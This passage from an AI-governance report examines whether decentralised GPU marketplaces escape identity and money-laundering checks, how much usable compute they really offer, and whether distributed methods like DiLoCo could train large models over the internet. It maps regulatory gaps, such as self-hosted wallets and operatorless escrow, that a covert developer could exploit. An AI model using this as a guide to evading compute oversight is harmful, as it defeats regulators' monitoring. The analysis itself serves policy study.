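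The company in that ruling failed the test because FinCEN found that its system's only purpose was to move money. It planned to take card payments from hotel guests and pay hotels in four Latin American countries with bitcoin from its own reserve. The company also could not use a separate exemption for payment processors, which requires payments to pass through a settlement system, such as a card network, that admits only regulated financial institutions. Bitcoin wallets don't meet this condition, and the same reasoning would deny the processor exemption to a marketplace that pays its providers in tokens.

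### The argument that selling computing is ordinary commerce

*Application of Money Services Business regulations to the rental of computer systems* (2014) is probably the closest FinCEN has come to ruling on GPU rental. A company had built machines for mining cryptocurrency and rented them to customers for between 24 hours and 30 days. The customers kept what they mined, and the company never touched their wallets. FinCEN decided that renting computers to others is "not an activity covered by FinCEN regulations", even if the customers used the coins to run exchanges, which are themselves money transmitters. FinCEN's 2019 guidance takes a similar view of companies that rent out mining power and pass the proceeds to their customers, unless they also hold the customers' wallets.

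A provider that rents out its own GPUs almost certainly has no duty under the Bank Secrecy Act to ask who the renter is. It is in nearly the same position as the company in FinCEN's 2014 letter, which rented out computers for mining cryptocurrency, because it is paid for its own service and forwards no payments to anyone. The letter covered only that company's facts, and FinCEN reserved the right to decide differently if they changed. Still, it's hard to see why renting out a machine for AI should count as a financial service when renting one out for mining does not.

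A marketplace company can make the same argument if it is the seller. io.net bills renters itself and pays its suppliers separately, so one could say that it buys computing wholesale and sells it retail, and that, like a shop paying its suppliers from its takings, it is not transmitting its customers' money.

If the providers are the sellers, the marketplace can still argue that it sells the service of making deals between strangers safe. FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business Regulations to a Company* (2014) concerned an online escrow firm. The buyer and seller agreed on terms, the buyer paid the firm, the seller shipped the goods, and the firm released the money after the buyer inspected and accepted them. FinCEN found that holding and forwarding the money was a necessary part of the escrow service, so the firm was not a money transmitter. A GPU marketplace also holds a renter's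 deposit until the provider has earned it.

### The argument that some marketplaces are payment intermediaries

On the same day as the escrow decision, FinCEN ruled against a similar business. FinCEN's *Whether a Company that Provides Online Real-Time Deposit, Settlement, and Payment Services* (2014) dealt with a platform that held buyers' money for property deals, auctions and other large purchases until the buyers released it. FinCEN said the escrow exemption applies only if the firm acts as an "independent arbiter" of whether both parties have met the terms, and this platform did not check whether they had. A 2008 decision also went against a company that paid merchants while keeping customers' details from them, because the company accepted any customer and any merchant and played no active part in their deals.

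The law firm Perkins Coie (2014) concluded from these rulings that, to be exempt, a firm holding buyers' money must also manage the transaction by setting conditions and checking that the parties have met them. Another exempt firm in these rulings even inspected goods and visited sites to settle disputes.

By this standard, the escrow on Akash does little. It releases rent as time passes, and a renter unhappy with the machines has to close the lease. No independent party decides whether the provider delivered what it promised. A marketplace that tests machines, refunds outages and rules on complaints has a better claim to the exemption, because it has to hold the money to do those things.

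The 2014 ruling may not cover prepaid credit like Vast.ai's, because the payment platform in that ruling let buyers pay only one designated seller per deal. Perkins Coie noted that a service whose customers keep a balance and spend it with several sellers would still need clarification from FinCEN, because the balance might count as "prepaid access", a separate regulated category with its own exemptions. A renter's balance on Vast.ai can pay for machines from many owners, but if Vast.ai is legally the seller, the balance is more like a deposit with a shop.

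Akash's Console is the closest to the hotel case. When a renter pays by card, Console takes in ordinary money and sends out AKT for a service that somebody else supplies. Console's operator could argue that it also provides software for setting up and managing leases, and that the renter's credit can only be spent on computing. But a renter can lease GPUs from Akash without Console, which makes it harder to argue that converting the money is necessary to the sale.

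Some marketplaces outside computing have accepted the regulated role. Airbnb, which matches travellers with homeowners, handles American payments through a subsidiary licensed as a money transmitter. This shows that a large marketplace can operate under these duties, but it doesn't prove that the law requires a licence, since a company may get one to avoid years of uncertainty.

FinCEN appears never to have published a ruling on a GPU marketplace. The argument that a platform is engaged in ordinary commerce rather than money transmission seems strong if the company sells computing under its own contract, and weak if it mainly converts a renter's money into tokens for another party. Most platforms fall between these cases, and their terms of service may matter as much as their technology.

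A marketplace that is exempt from the Bank Secrecy Act could still have to report large payments under tax law. Any American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report the payer's identity, and in 2021 Congress extended this rule to digital assets. In January 2024 the Internal Revenue Service told businesses to wait for regulations before applying the rule to digital assets. The rule covers ordinary sellers, so it would apply whether or not the marketplace is a money transmitter.

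### Foundations and programs without an operator

Many marketplaces have a foundation or company that issued the token. If this issuer sells the token to the public and has the power to redeem it, FinCEN is likely to treat it as an administrator. The agency fined Ripple Labs $700,000 in 2015 for selling its token, XRP, without registering as a money services business. A foundation that only awards tokens to providers for their work is harder to classify, since it is paying for a service. According to Wu, American securities and commodities regulators agreed on five categories of token in March 2026. Those categories determine which market rules apply, but a token's category does not by itself make its issuer a money transmitter.

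The foundation's status also has limited importance, because even a fully regulated foundation would have to identify only the people who bought tokens from it. Most buyers can get AKT on an exchange without dealing with the foundation.

Akash's own credit, ACT, has no obvious administrator. A program issues and cancels it under rules that token holders can change by vote, and no single company seems to decide each issuance or cancellation.

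FinCEN's 2019 guidance compares programs of this kind to bitcoin kiosks, the machines that sell cryptocurrency for cash. If such a program accepts and transmits value, the program, its owners or operators, or both can meet the definition of a money transmitter. The definition covers people who use the software to run a money-transmission business, but not people who only write it.

This works for a kiosk because somebody owns it, but nobody owns Akash's program in that way, so FinCEN would have to find a person with real control over the escrow. The people who run the computers that keep Akash's ledger could claim an exemption for firms that only supply communication or network access to a money transmitter. Akash's developers and token holders have some influence over the rules, but none of them can simply take a renter's deposit.

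In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said the department would not approve new charges of unlicensed money transmission against a third party over truly decentralised software, if the software only automates transactions between users and the third party has no custody or control of their money. A later administration could reverse this policy. For now, FinCEN has no obvious person it could require to identify the renters who deal directly with Akash's program.

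### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body whose standards on money laundering more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. Its standards bind governments, which must then write them into law. It uses the term "virtual asset service provider" for a business that does any of the following for somebody else:

- exchanges virtual assets for ordinary money
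- exchanges one virtual asset for another
- transfers virtual assets
- keeps or administers them
- provides financial services connected with an issuer's sale of them.

Renting out GPUs is not one of these activities, so a provider is outside the definition. A company that holds renters' tokens and passes them to providers might be keeping and transferring virtual assets for others. Under the Task Force's 2021 guidance, software is not a service provider, but people who keep "control or sufficient influence" over it may be, even when much of the service is automatic. "Sufficient influence" could cover more people than FinCEN's test of total independent control, so a country that followed the guidance closely might find a responsible person behind Akash where the United States finds none.

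The guidance does not cover credits that nobody can transfer, exchange or use outside a closed system, such as airline miles. ACT resembles these credits for the renter, but the provider ends up with AKT, which trades on exchanges.

The Task Force also has a "travel rule", which requires the sender's firm to give the recipient's firm both parties' names and account details. Countries may apply lighter requirements to transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. In June 2025 the Task Force counted 99 jurisdictions that had passed travel rule laws or were in the process of doing so.

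The rule works between two regulated firms. If the renter's exchange sends USDC to a self-hosted wallet, no firm receives the details, so the exchange collects them from its own customer and keeps them. When the renter then pays the escrow from that wallet, no regulated firm sends the payment, and there may be none receiving it.

### The European Union

One of the EU's two main laws, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), requires firms that provide cryptocurrency services to obtain authorisation. Its list of services is similar to the Task Force's and includes exchange, custody and transfers for clients. The last transition period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. Authorised firms must identify their customers and report suspicions under the EU's anti-money-laundering rules.

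Under MiCA, a marketplace could argue that selling computing is ordinary commerce. The regulation excludes digital assets that only their issuer accepts and that holders cannot transfer, and it exempts some offers of tokens that give access to an existing service or to a limited network of merchants. A firm that only holds or transfers such exempt tokens may not need authorisation. This exemption ends once the token trades on an exchange, as AKT, IO and RENDER do. Under MiCA's preamble, services provided in a "fully decentralised manner" without any intermediary should also fall outside the regulation's scope. Regulators therefore have to decide how much influence over a program makes somebody an intermediary, much as they would under the Task Force's guidance.

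The other law, the Transfer of Funds Regulation, applies the travel rule to transfers of any size between cryptocurrency firms. For a transfer above €1,000 between a customer's account and a self-hosted wallet, the firm must also assess whether the wallet belongs to the customer. If a renter in Paris withdraws €5,000 in USDC to pay for GPUs, the exchange should know the wallet's address and have some evidence of who controls it. An American exchange has no equivalent duty to check who controls the wallet, so an investigator may get a firmer link between a name and a wallet from a European exchange. Neither EU law covers the next payment if it goes from the renter's wallet to a provider without passing through a cryptocurrency firm.

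### What stablecoin issuers must do

Stablecoins are unusual among cryptocurrencies because a company issues them and can normally freeze the coins at a particular address. The GENIUS Act, a US law for these companies enacted in July 2025, treats approved issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. They must identify customers, monitor and report suspicious activity, comply with sanctions and be technically able to freeze or destroy coins when a lawful order requires it.

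The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rules for stablecoin issuers, on matters such as reserves and redemption. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. PYMNTS's *OCC Applying Bank Secrecy Act to Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reports that the OCC had already proposed in June to apply the Bank Secrecy Act to issuers.

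The proposal that matters most for GPU rental is FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), published on 22 June. According to *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026), the agencies proposed that an issuer identify only the customers it deals with itself, and provisionally rejected as unfeasible a "global" duty to identify everyone who holds its coins.

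Circle usually sells new USDC to exchanges and other big customers, which pass it on to everyone else. A renter who buys USDC on an exchange is the exchange's customer, and so is a provider who sells it there. Under the proposal, Circle would not have to learn either one's name, though it could still freeze their coins if a court or agency gave it an address. The agencies' objection to a global duty is understandable, because a coin may pass through many self-hosted wallets without any contact with the issuer. But without such a duty, even a GPU payment made entirely in a regulated stablecoin need not involve an identity check by the issuer.

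### The proposals that FinCEN withdrew

American banks and money transmitters must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and, under the travel rule, pass certain details to the next institution. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the record-keeping threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. FinCEN proposed the same change to the travel rule, and the agencies proposed wording that would expressly cover cryptocurrency.

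FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew the entire proposal in November 2026. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Moves to Withdraw Proposed Rule on Cross-Border Funds Transfer Reporting* (2026) reports that the notice became available for inspection on 6 November. The withdrawal took effect on 9 November. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), the agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the proposal could impose costs on small institutions and push people who send money home towards less supervised services. The agencies attributed the withdrawal to the time that had passed and to changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law.

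The lower limit would have made little difference to covert training. Renting hundreds of data-centre GPUs costs thousands of dollars a day, so the $3,000 limit already applies to payments on that scale if they pass through a covered firm.

The dropped wording on cryptocurrency could matter more. FinCEN's position has been that the existing rules already cover cryptocurrency, though Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* might suggest that it is now exempt, because it describes the proposal as one that would "apply the requirements to cryptocurrency". In the hotel case, FinCEN told the company that both rules would apply to any of its transfers that met the legal definition, and FinCEN's 2019 guidance says that cryptocurrency transfers can meet that definition. The withdrawal leaves this position in place, but the position is FinCEN's interpretation, which a firm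 could challenge in court more easily than an explicit regulation.

A month earlier, on 5 October, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn two other proposals, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda. The one that matters more for GPU rental, also from 2020, would have made banks and exchanges keep records of larger transactions with self-hosted wallets, verify their customers' identities and report the largest transactions. It would have applied when a renter moved cryptocurrency out of an exchange and when a provider moved its earnings in. It would not have covered the rent itself, which can go from the renter's wallet to the escrow without passing through a bank or exchange. The other proposal concerned services that mix many people's cryptocurrency together.

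### Sanctions apply without these duties

American sanctions bind every US person, including citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised in the United States and anyone inside the country. They apply to payments of any size, with no general exemption for ordinary commerce. The Treasury's sanctions office can impose civil penalties even on someone who did not know the customer was under sanctions. A person in Ohio who rents out a single GPU at home must therefore comply with sanctions law, although they have no obligations under the Bank Secrecy Act.

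In 2021, BitPay paid $507,375 to settle 2,102 apparent sanctions violations. It had checked its merchants against sanctions lists, but it let buyers in places such as Iran, North Korea and Crimea pay those merchants even though it held information, including IP addresses, that showed where the buyers were. A GPU marketplace that records its renters' IP addresses and ignores them could have the same problem.

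The law is again harder to apply to programs. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction some of the programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments private. The court reasoned that these programs were not "property" because nobody could own or alter them. Akash's software can be changed by vote, so the ruling may not protect it.

Sanctions law gives American providers and marketplaces a reason to identify their renters but doesn't directly require it. Like the export rule, it doesn't affect a covert developer it doesn't target.

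### Which steps are covered

The table shows a payment's path from the renter's bank to the provider's bank. "Covered" means that a firm must identify its customers, keep records and report suspicious activity.

| Step | Firm with the duty | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Renter's bank | The bank | Covered |
| Exchange where the renter buys cryptocurrency | The exchange | Covered in the US, the EU and most large markets |
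| Renter's self-hosted wallet | None | Not covered |
| Payment processor, if there is one | The processor | Covered, but its main customer is the marketplace |
| Marketplace company that takes the payment | The company, if it is a money transmitter | Disputed |
| Escrow in a program that nobody operates | None that FinCEN could easily name | Disputed in law, not covered in practice |
| Provider's self-hosted wallet | None | Not covered |
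| Exchange and bank where the provider cashes out | Both firms | Covered, but they identify the provider |

If FinCEN decided that every marketplace company was a money transmitter, renters on io.net, Vast.ai and Akash's Console would have to identify themselves, but those who deal directly with Akash's program still would not. The exchanges used by the renter and the provider would still check identity, but the renter's exchange has no reason to know about the GPUs, nor the provider's about the renter.

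## How much computing can really be rented

The GPU totals that marketplaces advertise are a poor guide to how many they can supply. GPU.net, one of the larger marketplaces by its own count, advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent some for their review, *GPU.net*, they could not book any SXM H100s or H200s, which have fast links to neighbouring chips. They eventually got a machine with one PCIe H100, whose links are usually slower, and another with two L40S cards. One of the machines had no GPU drivers.

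### From an advertised number to a usable one

An advertised total may include every device anyone has ever registered. The table shows what an analyst has to subtract to find how much of it a single developer could use for training.

| Devices that are | What drops out | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | The platform's advertised total |
| Online | Machines whose owners have left or switched them off | Daily counts from the dashboard over several weeks |
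| Verified as real | Fake devices, and cards weaker than their owners claim | Results of the platform's tests, or tests on a rented sample |
| Fit for training large models | Cards with too little memory or slow links | A breakdown by chip type and by number of chips per site |
| Free at the same time | Machines that other customers are using | The share in use, hour by hour |
| Open to a single renter | Machines that owners reserve or sell only by contract | Test orders of increasing size |

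Memory requirements rule out many of the cheaper cards. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,100 gigabytes, the combined memory of 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s. The data that passes through the model needs additional memory.

Even good chips deliver less computing than their specifications state. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the links between chips, running conditions such as overheating and faults, and owners who exaggerate. They run a site in Shanghai with 80 AI chips of five kinds, which they rate at 59.5 units, using the H100 as the standard. In a 720-hour month, the site billed about 33,000 unit-hours, equal to 46 units running nonstop. Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit of measurement, but their example shows that a site can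 deliver much less computing than its chip count implies.

The share of GPUs in use can change within weeks. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, studied Vast.ai during a rush to mine the token of Pearl, a new blockchain that rewards people for running calculations on GPUs. The share of Vast.ai's cheaper cards in use rose from about 57% before the rush to 94% at the end of May 2026. Of roughly 2,000 budget machines, about 860 would have been idle before the rush and 120 at the end of May.

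Data-centre chips were scarce even before that. On-demand rental was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find GPUs, struggled to find even 64 H100s or H200s in one place, and half the providers it asked had none left.

A count of idle machines on one day can understate how many a renter could collect over time. On Akash, a renter who keeps paying could keep each machine and add others as they become free. An analyst should therefore also record how many machines switch renters each week.

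In October 2025 io.net stopped renting whole physical servers through its website and referred anyone who wanted one to its sales staff. Customers can still rent virtual machines without speaking to anyone.

### The procedure applied to io.net

io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but Wu found that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day, depending on the measure. That is between 0.6% and 2% of the total. The registered figure includes devices that left long ago and fake ones from 2024.

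In April 2024, people tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to io.net, according to Ahmad Shadid, then its chief executive, in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. They did this because io.net was rewarding people for connecting GPUs. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many fakes got in. io.net spent several days blocking devices and changing its security.

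After the security update, the number of active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件*. The update also cut off genuine owners until they restarted and updated their software, so not all of the 590,000 lost connections were fake.

*IO.net 2024 Year in Review* (2025) claimed more than 300,000 "verified" GPUs in 139 countries, of which 6,000 were ready to join a cluster, a group of machines that work together. The 6,000 figure is more useful for judging how much computing can be rented for work that needs a cluster. The research firm Nansen later reported over 139,000 GPUs in more than 6,000 clusters for the same period, which looks like a garbled version of the company's statement.

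io.net does not publish a breakdown of active devices by chip in these reports, but its income gives a rough upper limit. According to Nansen, the network supplied 7.11 million compute hours in January 2025, when it was earning a little over $64,000 a day. January has 744 hours, so

7,110,000 ÷ 744 ≈ 9,600 devices

were working at any one time. This is more than Wu's count of active devices, perhaps because io.net's compute hours include ordinary processors as well as GPUs, as its *Clusters Page* explains. The average price works out at about 28 cents an hour.

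An H100 cost around $2 an hour at the time. If customers had spent the entire $64,000 on H100s, they would have been renting

64,000 ÷ (24 × 2) ≈ 1,300 H100s.

At that price, at most about 1,300 of the 9,600 devices could have been H100s, even if the other 8,300 had cost nothing. The rest were probably gaming cards, older chips and ordinary processors.

The number of idle H100s on io.net depends on the share in use. If that share had matched the one for Vast.ai's cheaper cards before the Pearl rush, about 1,000 H100s would have been idle for every 1,300 in use. At the level Vast.ai reached in May 2026, about 80 would have been idle for every 1,300.

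| io.net devices that are | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 327,000 | The platform's own figure |
| Online | 2,000 to 7,000 | Wu |
| Verified and ready to cluster | About 6,000 | The platform's own figure for 2024 |
| Fit for training large models | At most 1,300 H100s in use, plus idle ones | Calculated from income in January 2025 |
| Free at the same time | At most 80 to 1,000 H100s | Calculated from the share in use on Vast.ai |
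| Open to a single renter | Fewer than that | Only test orders would show |

The last numbers are rough because the share in use comes from a different platform and year. But they would have to be off by a factor of more than 300 for the advertised total to be correct.

More recent earnings show no sign of rapid growth. In *IO.net February 2025 Monthly Report* (2025), the company reported average earnings of $69,000 a day and a running total of $8.5 million. The total reached $20 million in October 2025, according to SolanaFloor's *io.net Crosses $20 Million in Total Network Earnings*. The network therefore earned about $11.5 million over those seven and a half months, or roughly $49,000 a day.

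### How marketplaces test whether hardware is real

io.net now tests devices with an hourly puzzle, which its guide *Proof of Work* explains, but never while a customer is renting them. The device has to find a number that produces a result with a certain number of zeros at the start when a standard scrambling formula (a hash function) is applied. There is no known shortcut, so the device has to guess, and each extra binary zero doubles the expected number of guesses. Checking the answer takes one calculation. A slow device therefore gives itself away by taking too long.

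Different cards can make guesses at similar speeds, so io.net also checks that the device has as much memory as its owner claims. The tests can occupy a device for up to 15 minutes an hour. A device that fails may lose its rewards and its "verified" label.

A separate daily test, described in io.net's *Cluster Verification Test*, puts the memory under load and requires the device to stay connected for 60 minutes. This is a weak test of whether a device could support a training run that lasts months. The penalty is also light, since a device that fails more than three times in a calendar month loses its rewards for 12 hours, less than 2% of the month.

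Li and colleagues argue that checks should be frequent enough to make exaggeration unprofitable. In its simplest form, the condition is

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from the false claim.

By that standard the daily test alone would deter few people, and the hourly puzzle does most of the work.

The puzzle has a weakness too, because hash puzzles don't use tensor cores, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Modern GPUs use these special circuits to multiply matrices (large tables of numbers), which makes up more than 90% of the arithmetic in a language model. The researchers tested alternatives, including timed matrix multiplications, which would take noticeably longer on a card without fast tensor cores, and a check on whether data is really in the GPU's own memory. They describe the results as indicators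 of what a machine is doing, not proof, because its owner may control both the software and the hardware.

For some data-centre chips, Nvidia offers stronger evidence. Each chip leaves the factory with a secret identity and can sign a statement about its firmware. The renter checks that the signature leads back to Nvidia and that nobody has altered the firmware, following steps like those in io.net's *Confidential Compute Attestation Guide*. Akash announced similar protection in July 2026, according to Simplify's company profile *Akash Network*. Before that, its renters relied on a provider's reputation and security audits.

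According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), this method does not help a renter of gaming cards or show where a machine is. Monfared and colleagues also cite practical, low-cost attacks on it. It is still much better evidence than a puzzle for an analyst who only wants to know how many H100s a platform has.

### The main marketplaces compared

Wu notes that no independent body monitors the gap between claimed and actual capacity. The table therefore combines figures that vary in date and quality. Those marked "own" come from the platform itself.

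| Marketplace | GPUs | Data-centre chips by type | Share in use | Revenue | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | 334 on average | No breakdown | 25% (84 GPUs) | $253,250 in the quarter | About 235, and at most 334 if none is faster than an H100 |
| io.net, early 2025 | 2,000 to 7,000 active devices | No breakdown | No comparable figure | $69,000 a day in February (own) | About 1,400 in use, calculated from revenue |
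| Vast.ai, 31 May 2026 | About 2,000 budget machines | 10 offers of H100s and 20 of A100s (own listings) | 94% of cheaper cards (own data) | No figure | 16 to 130 in the data-centre offers |
| GPU.net | 121,000 (own) | H100s and H200s, mostly not bookable | No figure | No figure | Cannot be computed |
| Aethir, first half of 2025 | No figure | No breakdown | No figure | Up 96% in the first quarter | Cannot be computed |

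The Akash figures come from the research firm Messari, as reported in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. TokenPost gives the share in use as 33.7%, but 84 is only 25% of 334. The higher figure may be an average of daily percentages. Both percentages are well below the 60% that Akash Network has advertised, along with "1,000+ GPUs".

Akash's revenue also gives a rough estimate of its computing capacity. The network earned about $2,800 a day from leases in the first quarter of 2026, enough to rent 59 H100-equivalents around the clock at $2 an hour each. If a quarter of the hardware was in use, the whole network had about 235. The $2 rate is also reasonable for gaming cards, since an RTX 4090 is about a sixth of an H100-equivalent and cost about 34 cents an hour on Vast.ai before the Pearl rush. Some of Akash's revenue comes from ordinary processors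 rather than GPUs, so its true GPU capacity is probably lower.

Akash's GPU capacity fell by 57.5% in one quarter, from nearly 800 GPUs to 334, and its lease revenue fell by 45%. A dashboard reading from around May 2026, reported in AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally*, showed 217 GPUs available. Akash would therefore have had trouble supplying the roughly 320 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP, even if one renter rented every available GPU.

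Basu counted offers on Vast.ai, each of which can include several chips. The data-centre hardware listed was equivalent to about 16 H100s if each offer had one chip, or about 130 if each had eight. These totals treat an A100, the H100's predecessor, as about a third as fast as an H100. Basu also counted exactly 64 offers for each of three gaming cards, which suggests that the search stopped at 64 results and the true numbers were higher.

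Aethir is the most important gap in the table because it deals mainly in data-centre machines. *Aethir thrives in H1 as revenue soars 96% on AI demand* (Gitonga, 2025) reports growth but no count of chips. Bittensor's network earned $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wu, about 170 times as much as Akash's leases. Much of that pays for finished AI services, such as answers from a running model, so it can't be used to estimate how many GPUs a renter could use for training.

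### Token subsidies

Many providers would earn very little from customers alone. As noted earlier, Chutes, Bittensor's leading sub-network, paid out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as customers paid. At the lower ratio, a provider receives $20 in tokens for every dollar of customer revenue, or $21 in all. If the token loses half its value, the provider receives only $11, even though customers are spending as much as before. A provider whose electricity and hosting cost more than that has a reason to leave.

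Rewards can also fall without any change in the token's price. In December 2025, Bittensor cut the number of new tokens it issues each day from 7,200 to 3,600, under a schedule fixed in advance. Other networks depend less on subsidies. Wu found a narrower gap at io.net than at Bittensor, and io.net's newer formula, which sets rewards in dollars, should protect its providers from some of the swings in the token's price.

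Listed supply should therefore shrink when token prices fall, but the two are only loosely related. Akash's capacity fell by more than half in a quarter when AKT's price rose by 41.6%. Much of that rise came in late March, probably too late to keep the providers who left. They may also have left because the GPU shortage let anyone with data-centre chips get better terms elsewhere.

### Could higher prices bring in more machines?

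A determined buyer may be able to attract much more computing than the marketplaces now offer. The best evidence is Pearl, a blockchain that launched around March 2026. Basu estimated that by the end of May it had drawn in computing equal to 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards. That is equivalent to roughly 40,000 H100s, since an H100 does Pearl's calculations about eight times as fast as an RTX 3090. Pearl's rewards were worth about $1.6 million a day. No marketplace in the table has close to that much hardware.

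Most of the machines would have been awkward to train a large model on. Basu sorted 8,012 of them by speed, and only 289 (3.6%) were roughly as fast as an H100 or faster. That share may be a little too low, because older data-centre chips such as the A100 are hard to tell from gaming cards by speed alone.

So few H100s joined because their owners could earn more by renting them out elsewhere. An H100 earned about $1.63 an hour on Pearl, while the middle price for renting one out on Vast.ai was $4.18. Owners of gaming cards had no better-paying alternative.

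Pearl also took machines away from renters. Basu cites a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl, and average prices for the cheaper cards on Vast.ai rose by 38%. Basu attributes 23 percentage points of that rise to Pearl, because prices for data-centre GPUs, which few people used for mining, rose by 15% over the same period. A new source of demand can therefore increase the number of GPUs in use while leaving fewer available for other users.

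Higher prices have been slow to bring more data-centre chips onto the rental market. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and SemiAnalysis still found almost none to rent. Customers who had H100s renewed their contracts, and buyers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. A developer with enough money could outbid some of these customers, but most owners preferred contracts of a year or more, which they negotiate directly with the customer.

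The supply could grow much further over several years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines volunteer training networks, the largest of which, Templar, was running at an effective 9 × 10^17 operations per second in December 2025. That is about what 2,300 H100s deliver in a well-run data centre. Epoch AI estimates that such networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on comparisons with the volunteer science project Folding@home and with Bitcoin mining. Folding@home relied on goodwill and Bitcoin on mining rewards, and a covert developer could not openly appeal for either kind of support. Still, both examples show that a great deal of privately owned hardware can be mobilised.

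### Compared with the world's AI chips

By a generous count, the marketplaces with usable figures have about 7,500 H100-equivalents in total. This count treats all 7,000 of io.net's active devices and all 334 of Akash's GPUs as H100s, and adds 130 H100-equivalents for the data-centre offers on Vast.ai. It leaves out Aethir, Render and the Vast.ai machines that customers were already using.

Single sites are far larger. According to Epoch AI, the largest in December 2025 was Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. State of AI's *Compute Index*, with data to October 2026, lists 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, and 24,000 H100s at Voltage Park, a much smaller cloud company.

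Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, and it has grown since. The marketplaces' 7,500 would be about 0.05% of that stock and 2.5% of the New Carlisle site. If including the missing platforms made the total ten times larger, it would still be only a quarter of that site. But 7,500 H100s in one place could pass 10^25 FLOP in about 40 days, so the small share of world supply does not by itself rule out a training run that regulators would care about.

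## Whether machines linked by the internet can train a large model

The marketplaces' 7,500 H100-equivalents are spread across many sites, and internet connections are about a thousand times slower than the links inside a data centre. Training methods developed since 2023 solve much of this problem. The largest known training run over the internet, Covenant-72B, used about half the computing that the proposed treaty would allow and about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

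### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model on many groups of chips at once. Each group holds a copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. At every step, each group calculates how to change every parameter so that its copy predicts that data better. The result, called a gradient, has one number for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients, update their copies identically and begin the next step together, so one late group delays all the others.

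According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same data-centre server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes a second, and a training step can take less than a second. Internet connections usually carry hundreds of megabits a second (a byte is eight bits). A message and its reply take tens or hundreds of milliseconds over the internet, compared with a few millionths of a second in a data centre.

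Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At every step, a site sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter. With an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, typical of a home connection, a single exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, about 63 million per step, which makes roughly 235,000 steps. The exchanges alone would therefore take

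235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years.

Most providers with data-centre chips have faster connections than this, but even at one gigabit a second the exchanges would take about 300 years. Training a large model over the internet would therefore require a different method.

### Many local steps between exchanges

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site train alone for a while. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ_old. Site m then trains its own copy on its own data for H steps and ends up with θ_m. After that, the M sites combine their work:

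Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Each site calculates how far its copy has moved from the starting model, and the sites average these differences. OuterOpt is the rule that uses this average to update the starting model. It usually includes momentum, so the model also moves partly in the direction of earlier updates. Every site then replaces its copy with the updated model, θ_new, and trains alone for another H steps.

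Because the sites exchange data once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H. With H = 500, Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years falls to 10. The 2023 paper that introduced DiLoCo reported only a small loss of quality at that setting. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to estimate the connection speed that a 671-billion-parameter model would need for its chips to spend half their time computing. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second between sites, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needed 1.7.

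The copies diverge while they train separately, which makes the combined model somewhat worse. Charles and colleagues found that this effect grows with H but is smaller for larger models.

DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the figure used above, a server with eight H100s can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the training data needs memory too. To train a larger model, a developer would have to rent bigger sites or split the model across several sites.

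### Smaller updates

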